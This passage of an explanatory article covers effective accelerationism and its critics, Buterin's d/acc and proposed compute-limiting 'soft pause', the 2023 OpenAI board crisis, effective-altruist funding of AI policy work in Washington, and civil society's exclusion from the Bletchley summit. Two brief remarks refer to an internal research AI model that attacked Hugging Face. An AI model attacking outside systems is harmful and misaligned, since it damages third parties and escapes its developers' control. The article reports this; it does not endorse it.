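Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge in a footnote that Nick Land had already described capitalism as a form of intelligence. In Land's philosophy, capitalism leads to human extinction and the creation of an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Jezos and bayeslord kept Land's view of capitalism but replaced this outcome with a more hopeful one, in which civilisation and consciousness spread to the stars.

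### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people should do. Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wants the nutrients in her body to feed younger living things. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that adherents answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because it will win. If the outcome is certain, however, the movement is unnecessary, because the same thing would happen without it.

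The physics also gives no reason to favour companies over governments. Jezos and bayeslord count states among the larger organisms that compete for resources, so a state that regulates AI is as much a part of the process as a company that builds it. Early in the notes they write that life turns free energy into entropy, but later they write that civilisation turns it into "utility". A forest fire produces a lot of entropy but no utility, so the argument needs a further premise about what is worth having.

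Adherents can justify acceleration without appealing to the will of the universe, since most people want life and intelligence to continue. Jezos and bayeslord argue that a civilisation that tries to stay as it is will eventually fail, and that it needs new sources of energy, most of which lie outside the solar system. They also argue against central control, which is the best part of the theory. In their view, officials see only part of a complex society and use models too simple to predict what their rules will do, and a mistake at the top affects everyone below. Many competing experiments should find better answers. Economists have long made similar arguments for markets.

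The notes by Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. By analogy, an economy should improve faster when people try many different things. But selection works by removing failures, and the rest of the population has to survive them. Suppose that 100 companies each run an experiment with an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and each further experiment raises it. The argument works for products whose failures harm a limited number of people, but it works for AI in general only if the risk of extinction is negligible, which they do not show.

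### Whether human survival matters

The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and compare the wish to keep intelligence in human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and expects that consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg News called some of this "deeply unsettling". Gebru and Torres accuse both accelerationists and effective altruists of wanting this future.

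A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought it dishonest to conclude that e/acc's followers would accept an AI that kills everyone. According to the commenter, Jezos did not expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This reasoning protects people only if replacing them would reduce consciousness, and a world in which a trillion conscious machines had replaced eight billion humans might contain more of it. The notes also dismiss the possibility that unconscious machines will take over, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage, but offer no evidence for this.

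The commenter said the real disagreement was about whether markets make AI safe. Someone who trusts markets expects customers to abandon a harmful system and competitors to replace it. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less plausible for the internal research model that attacked Hugging Face, because it had no customers.

### The movement's rise in 2023

E/acc spread mainly through jokes, memes and live audio conversations on Twitter. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles. In November supporters held a party in San Francisco called "Keep AI Open", where the musician Grimes was the DJ and a banner read "Accelerate or die", according to the New York Times. Part of the appeal to investors was the movement's support for start-up investment. In a post quoted by Mother Jones, Jezos called giving money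 to charity "a waste" and recommended investing in start-ups instead.

The removal of Sam Altman that month brought the movement a much larger audience. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and was supposed to put humanity's interests before those of investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman had his job back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

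Two of those three, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of an effective altruist charity. Accelerationists said the affair proved that effective altruists were unfit to govern AI, since they had nearly destroyed the leading company out of fear of an imaginary danger. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, also blamed the directors' effective altruism in an article for The Information. This reading had some support, as The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

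Most of the participants' later statements point to a different reason. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, found in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. On a podcast that May, Toner said Altman had concealed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

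Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time and the third director to leave, wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified about the memo in 2025. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

Safety did play some part, because directors cannot supervise it if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them. But any director could object to a chief executive they didn't believe, whatever they thought about extinction. The board said almost nothing in public at the time, which let its critics attribute a motive to it. Toner and McCauley later drew the opposite lesson to the accelerationists, writing in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments need to regulate them.

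The phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream after Altman's return, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay that treats both movements as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. On 1 December, the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Audio analysts at the University of Colorado Denver found that the two voices matched. Studio Dirt reported that Jezos had about 67,000 followers by then, and Forbes said that the public had an interest in knowing who he was. Verdon also had a commercial interest in AI as the founder of Extropic, a company designing chips that use random physical fluctuations to run AI models with less energy. Extropic raised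 more than 14 million dollars, according to Deep Tech Week's *Beff Jezos*, a promotional profile.

A day after the Forbes article, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence conference in California that moving fast and breaking things, an attitude she linked to "effective acceleration", was too dangerous for AI. Her department was responsible for collecting the reports that Biden's executive order required from developers.

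### Vitalik Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto on 27 November in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed with much of the manifesto. Using a chart of life expectancy over the past century, he argued that better food, sanitation and medicine had outweighed even the world wars, and that delaying such progress by a decade would do great harm. But he thought the direction of technology mattered as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit would not find the right direction by themselves. He considered AI fundamentally different from other technologies and extinction risk a serious concern. The people he thanked for comments included Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

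Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The *d* stands for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" or "differential". He argued that people should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect themselves than to attack others, especially those that don't concentrate power. He wanted protection against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and false information. Better ventilation, for example, protects people from a new virus before anyone has identified it, and is of little use to an attacker.

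Buterin disliked an assumption he saw on both sides of the debate. Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, quotes his complaint about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He had also polled his followers on three platforms about technology too dangerous for everyone to have, and they voted overwhelmingly to delay it for ten years rather than let one group monopolise it. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but many are the sort of libertarians whom accelerationists hoped to recruit.

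In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) praised the essay for combining ideas that people often think conflict. D/acc avoids e/acc's worst mistake because it gives a reason to prefer some technologies to others. It also improves on Howard's hope that defenders will outnumber attackers, because it calls for building the defences first. Its main difficulty is that many tools can be used for both attack and defence. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether to repair the flaws or exploit them. Defences against human attackers might also do little against an AI system much more capable than the people who built the defences.

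In January 2025 Buterin returned to that problem. According to ChainCatcher (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, he proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and equipping industrial hardware with controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. The machines would run only while international bodies kept approving them, and approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines while running their own. If developers tripled the efficiency of their training methods every year, they would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. This "soft pause" is a far more drastic intervention than the reporting rules many accelerationists opposed.

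### The label after 2023

D/acc attracted some practical work. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for founders of defensive start-ups. In the same January 2025 essay, Buterin (2025) described a first d/acc event the previous autumn. He also reported progress on open-source vaccines and on cryptographic proofs for government identity documents, though he did not claim that d/acc had started all of these projects.

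E/acc is harder to track because its supporters describe it as leaderless and it has no membership to count. Verdon appeared under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast at the end of December 2023 and continued to run Extropic, which showed its first hardware in October 2025. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, several technology executives and investors welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. In June 2026, Science and Culture Today reported, Lê wrote that Land's ideas were reaching politicians and technologists in distorted forms and differed radically from what most people now meant by accelerationism.

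## Press investigations of effective-altruist money in Washington

In the autumn of 2023, Politico reporters investigated effective altruism's funding, whereas accelerationists mostly attacked its beliefs. The reporters wrote about people working on AI policy in London and Washington whom the movement paid or influenced. Critics on the left, and later on the right, took many of the names and sums they cited from these articles.

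### Rishi Sunak's advisers

The first article appeared on 14 September, seven weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In March a British government white paper had said only that existential risk from AI was "high impact, low probability". By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was raising the risk in speeches, and Politico attributed this partly to advisers close to effective altruism. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, chaired the government's £100 million taskforce. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had received money from effective altruist donors. They included the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, had told an effective altruist conference in June that people who cared about AI safety should look for jobs in government.

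The grants and appointments can be checked, but the claim that they changed Sunak's mind is a guess. ChatGPT and the two open letters could have alarmed him even without such advisers. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, said that groups like his had petitioned ministers for years and were probably no better at it than before. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he told Politico. A government spokesperson disputed the movement's influence and said Clifford was not part of its core. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, said this branch of the movement had become "very subservient to the AI companies".

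Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) also named Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The government did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

Two of the men in these stories later went to Anthropic. Sunak applied in 2025 to become a paid senior adviser, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) from ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs. openDemocracy covered Clifford's move in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke*. Both appointments look bad, but neither is evidence of what they wanted in 2023.

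### The Horizon fellows

On 13 October Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022, was paying more than a dozen fellows to work on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed AI licensing with Josh Hawley, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

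| Recipient of Open Philanthropy's money | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Work on AI safety |
| CSET, Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND Corporation | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
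| RAND Corporation | May 2023 | About $10 million | Biosecurity, according to Politico |

The legal basis, according to Bordelon, was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, which usually keep paying their salaries. An office can therefore get an expert it could not afford, but an outside funder decides how long the money lasts and may have an interest in what the expert writes. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their backers had an interest. Fortune (2023) covered the story four days later and compared it with technology companies' own lobbying.

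Bordelon's sources made two accusations, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. The first was that the money steered Congress's attention towards future catastrophes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said Congress had a short attention span for technology and might act only once. Open Philanthropy had never hidden its interest in catastrophic risk, so the accusation depended on whether its fellows had influence. Its website listed "drafting legislation" among their tasks, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives. But nobody identified a clause that a fellow had written. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing. Heinrich's said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do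 with AI policy.

The second accusation was that the funders and their friends would profit. The ties were certainly close:

- Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member.
- Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.
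- Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario.

Stretton said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Stretton inferred this from the ties, since the companies did not pay Horizon's fellows, and assumed that Anthropic wanted what the fellows' backers wanted. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had written in June that licensing "looks like picking winners".

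### What Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said the fellows held varied views and that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Bordelon had also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the programme would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

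Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while it was paying them directly. It also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. Levine called the idea of a financial motive "misguided" and said the $30 million for OpenAI had been a grant for safety work that bought no shares. Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. The promise removes the prospect of personal gain, though a foundation with more money to give away also has more influence.

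Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who would be exempt because they build less dangerous systems. But Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji thought only the leading companies could cope with a licensing regime. Levine is right about a threshold as high as the general one in President Biden's order. His argument is weaker for Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, because it also covered facial recognition models, which much smaller companies sell.

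### Fellows paid by technology companies

The best comparison is Bordelon's next article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023). It reported on 3 December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay six new AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had run science fellowships for 50 years, employed the fellows. Two of the six worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

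Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft and OpenAI, had suggested the programme to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July. He then asked for money from friends who ran technology companies. The companies supplied about 35 per cent of the funding, and Horizon gave $150,000. The AAAS said donors had no say in who was hired or where they worked, much as Horizon had said of its own programme. Mundie thought anyone who wanted good policy should talk to "the people who actually are doing the stuff".

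Others had done the same for years. TechCongress, a non-profit started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, had placed nearly 100 fellows in Congress, though it had since stopped taking corporate money. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had one fellow "presented by" Google and another by Facebook. Winters (2022) pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that a philanthropy belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in AI, had indirectly paid staff of the White House science office.

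Horizon was therefore following an ordinary practice, and its link to the companies was less direct than the AAAS programme's. The practice can still be wrong. Zach Graves, who ran a right-of-centre technology think tank, said the fellowships with company names attached were probably legal and almost certainly unethical. People on all sides blamed Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep specialists. Zwetsloot hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary.

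### RAND and the executive order

On 15 December Politico reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank that has long advised the US government, had been "a driving force" behind the reporting rules in Biden's executive order (opening summary, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, 2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House, and he had recently become a trustee of Anthropic. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had worked with him in the White House.

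The evidence about RAND was stronger than in the Horizon story. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny said at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico had a recording of such a meeting. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, confirmed that its staff had helped draft the executive order. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), he describes RAND's job as doing research and sharing it with policymakers.

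People disagreed about whether RAND's role was normal. An unnamed AI researcher, quoted by Liberty Nation from the Politico article, thought RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation" because it was the first to recommend important provisions. At the October meeting, a RAND employee also worried that Open Philanthropy's money might damage the think tank's reputation for objectivity, according to CryptoRank's *RAND's role in shaping Biden's AI policy*.

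Bordelon's October article had reported that Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations set up by the founder of eBay, on 19 April, the month of RAND's first grant. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it, and he asked the recipients to keep it and his name "off the public internet". Hiday explained that the draft was unfinished. He said that RAND had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis" and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations.

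RAND helped to write the order and Open Philanthropy paid RAND, but this does not show that the payment produced the text. Officials already knew Matheny and Alstott as former colleagues, and both men probably held their views before the grants arrived. Open Philanthropy seems to have paid them because it agreed with them. Matheny and Alstott also favoured licensing, which the order did not require. A donor can still affect policy by giving people who already agree with it the time and staff to have a draft ready when an official asks.

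The money had broader uses than the reporting suggested. Politico described the second grant of 2023 as $10 million to study biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's website gives the sum as $10.5 million, for Matheny to spend at his discretion, and lists as its uses a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology and security. Funding continued after the publicity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) records another $2.5 million and praises Matheny's earlier work in government. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) a further $2.5 million.

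### The culture clash and the first lobbyists

Politico's last long article of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described effective altruists as a tribe of young, mostly white and male people who lived in group houses. One biosecurity researcher noticed that they liked to go by their initials, and called the movement a cult. Another, speaking anonymously, described "an epic infiltration". None of this is evidence about legislation, and an article about young lobbyists for any other cause might describe similar habits.

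The article is more useful on how the money affected researchers. Several critics asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism funded their employers. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre answered that its work on large biological threats predated the grants and did not concern existential risk. If people are afraid to criticise a funder, agreement among those it pays is weaker evidence, even if the funder never asked for it.

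Samuel Hammond, an economist at Graves's think tank, defended the movement. He thought effective altruists meant what they said and deserved credit for working on AI risk nearly ten years before others noticed it. He dismissed the charge of distraction and accused the critics of having well-funded activists of their own. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, recalled that people had called its pandemic work speculative before COVID. He accepted that experts disagreed about AI and wanted people to weigh the arguments instead of dismissing them. Congressman Ted Lieu believed the people who warned him were sincere, but he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

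On 23 February 2024 Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two non-profits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists. Each had spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for high-risk systems, liability for severe harm and a power to halt projects in an emergency. Critics called this a smokescreen and said it would keep out small competitors.

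These sums were tiny by Washington standards. Amazon, Meta, Google's parent company and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, according to OpenSecrets figures in a press report that Espiritdescali reposted on a discussion site. Those totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, and the safety groups' totals leave out fellowships and grants to think tanks, so the gap in influence over AI was smaller than the gap in spending. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* counts 460 organisations that lobbied on AI that year, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Any hold that Open Philanthropy's network had on Washington in October 2023 did not last long. Later in 2024, Politico's own *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta was winning. Lieu, who had once said AI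 "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly which harm a law was supposed to prevent.

### Senator Cruz's letter

On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cites Politico for most of what it alleges about RAND's part in the order, but it draws a conclusion that few of Politico's sources would have accepted. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had feared that talk of catastrophe would crowd out work on bias and misinformation. Cruz thought that work on misinformation was the real purpose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

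1. The Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked.
2. RAND had taken money from the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation.
3. RAND then wrote "substantial" drafts for the executive order, especially for Section 4, which dealt with safety standards and reporting.
4. Vice President Harris had named misinformation among the dangers of AI.
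5. The order's safety rules were therefore a way to control what Americans could see and share.

The first four steps have at least some support. The fifth does not follow from them, and Cruz quotes no clause of the order that governs what a model may output. His best evidence is a RAND paper which suggested that the government might set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", but RAND published it in April 2024, almost six months after Biden signed the order. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

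In a footnote, Cruz cited "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", by Brian Chen of Data & Society, as a source for Harris's broad definition of AI risk. Cruz took the breadth of the definition as a sign of censorship. Chen's piece had criticised the administration from the left, and he wanted the government to do more about present harms.

Cruz's five questions, listed in Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), covered RAND's part in the drafting, the staff involved, its meetings, and any federal money it had received for work on misinformation or AI. He sent other letters that year to federal agencies about staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

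### Documents and counter-charges in 2025 and 2026

The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, later found that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes the network look less partisan than Cruz had suggested. Senator Jim Banks, one of the Republicans hosting a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office did not say whether its fellow had worked on the bill. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

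In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), the Washington Examiner published government records showing that Matheny, while in the White House, had used the 1970 act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported. Georgetown University kept paying him, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, which makes the arrangement quite different from Horizon's. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

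Moskovitz and Tuna had by then moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that they did so partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The critics had been right that the shares created such a perception, and the move came more than a year after Politico's first articles.

Much of what followed was political fighting. In April 2026 The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, reported that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives. David Sacks, repeating Cruz's theme, called it "a censorship power play". In June the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that donors around Moskovitz had spent $5.9 billion. That figure is a poor measure of political spending, since the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health.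 Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* pointed out that a *New York Post* article on the claim quoted the head of Build American AI without saying who paid for his group. Build American AI's backers, through the political fund Leading the Future, included Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI, while Anthropic had given $20 million to the other side.

The same month, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Texas, where they met Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Such a trip is at least as direct a form of access as a fellowship.

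After the Hugging Face attack in July and the calls for a slowdown that followed, investigators on the right returned to the subject. *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated" campaign by effective altruists. It showed that organisers of an open letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees shared funders and former employers. But it also counted as evidence an old account on an effective altruist web forum and a donation to the same political fund as Anthropic. Such links show that people know one another or agree, but do not prove that they planned a campaign together.

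AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that by November a White House memo was accusing the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for farmed animals. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that attention since the summer had made people curious and that the movement was growing again. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said.

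## Unions and rights groups at the Bletchley Park summit

Matt Clifford, one of the advisers in Politico's story about Rishi Sunak, was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley Park summit. In early October 2023 he wrote on X that about 100 people would attend, split roughly equally among ministers, heads of leading AI companies, academics and representatives of international civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as unions and campaign groups). He said the limit was due to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). An equal split would have given civil society groups worldwide about 25 places.

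### The guest list

The final list from the UK government, dated the day before the summit, names 120 bodies.

| Category | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Stanford University, Royal Society, RAND, AI Now Institute |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Tencent, the trade body techUK |
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Council of Europe |

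Half of the 40 industry bodies at the summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

The largest category of participants at the summit, academia and civil society, had 46 members, most of them universities, research institutes and learned societies. None was a trade union, and Amnesty International and Liberty, two of the best-known human rights organisations in Britain, were also absent. The only body with human rights in its name was the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, which African governments set up.

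The summit's participant list included several critics of extinction talk, among them the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society. It also included groups that worry about extreme risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy. The two sides were about equal in number, so the organisers cannot fairly be accused of excluding either one. But they left out nearly every organisation that represents a large membership, especially those that represent workers.

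### How the government set the agenda

Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, opened formal preparations in early September, when the government published five objectives. Three of them name frontier AI, and none mentions discrimination, jobs or surveillance. Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, began talks with other countries and leading AI companies. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups and met some of them separately, according to the UK government's introduction to the summit.

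A wider consultation followed. The UK government said that it included 24 events before the summit, with hundreds of participants, and that ministers attended most of the events. Participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda but also raised deepfakes, bias, lost jobs and online fraud. Some said that complex rules would favour the largest companies. The government warned that its summary was not a consensus view and that it had not asked for evidence.

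These critics were commenting on an agenda that already existed. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan* complained that the only parts open to everyone were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of short essays from the defence and security think tank RUSI, Stephanie Hare called civil society the "ghost at the feast". She thought the government's four preliminary events, held with three academic bodies and techUK, could not replace the knowledge of unions, civil liberties groups and children's rights organisations.

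### The open letter to Sunak

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Three groups coordinated it: the TUC, a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online.

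The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI". They called it a closed event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The harms they cited instead were dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and large technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

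Unions gave the letter most of its numbers. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* gives the size of three federations that signed:

- The International Trade Union Confederation has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories.
- The European Trade Union Confederation has 45 million in 41 countries.
- The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, has 12.5 million.

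These figures overlap, because national federations also belong to international ones, and a federation's signature is weak evidence of what its members think of extinction risk. But the organisers could not easily have dismissed the signatories as a fringe. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International and the National Union of Journalists also signed, as did Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed although both had places at the summit.

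The signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not ask for any particular law, which made it easier for a teachers' union and a privacy charity to sign the same letter but meant that Sunak could have met much of the request by inviting more people. Two days' notice was too short for that, so the letter could influence later policy and press coverage more than it could influence the summit.

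The signatories also did not deny that future AI might be dangerous. They wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This was a milder position than the general argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, which represents service workers, called the exclusion of workers "shameful". She also thought AI could improve many people's work if they had the right protections and shared in the gains.

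### The government's defence

The government defended its narrow agenda by pointing to work on other risks at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. It also cited its white paper on AI regulation in Britain. It wanted the summit to complement this work rather than duplicate it.

The division of labour is sensible for international talks, since nobody else had brought American, Chinese and company representatives together to discuss loss of control. It is less convincing for Britain. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that the government would not rush to regulate, and asked how it could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". That is a fair question about models that don't exist yet, but a poor reason to delay rules on software that dismisses workers, which unions and regulators had been studying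 for years.

In the same speech Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk "right now", but that its consequences would be so serious that the summit had to consider it. He and the signatories therefore agreed that the danger was not immediate, but disagreed about whether an international meeting should put a severe, uncertain danger first.

### The counter-events

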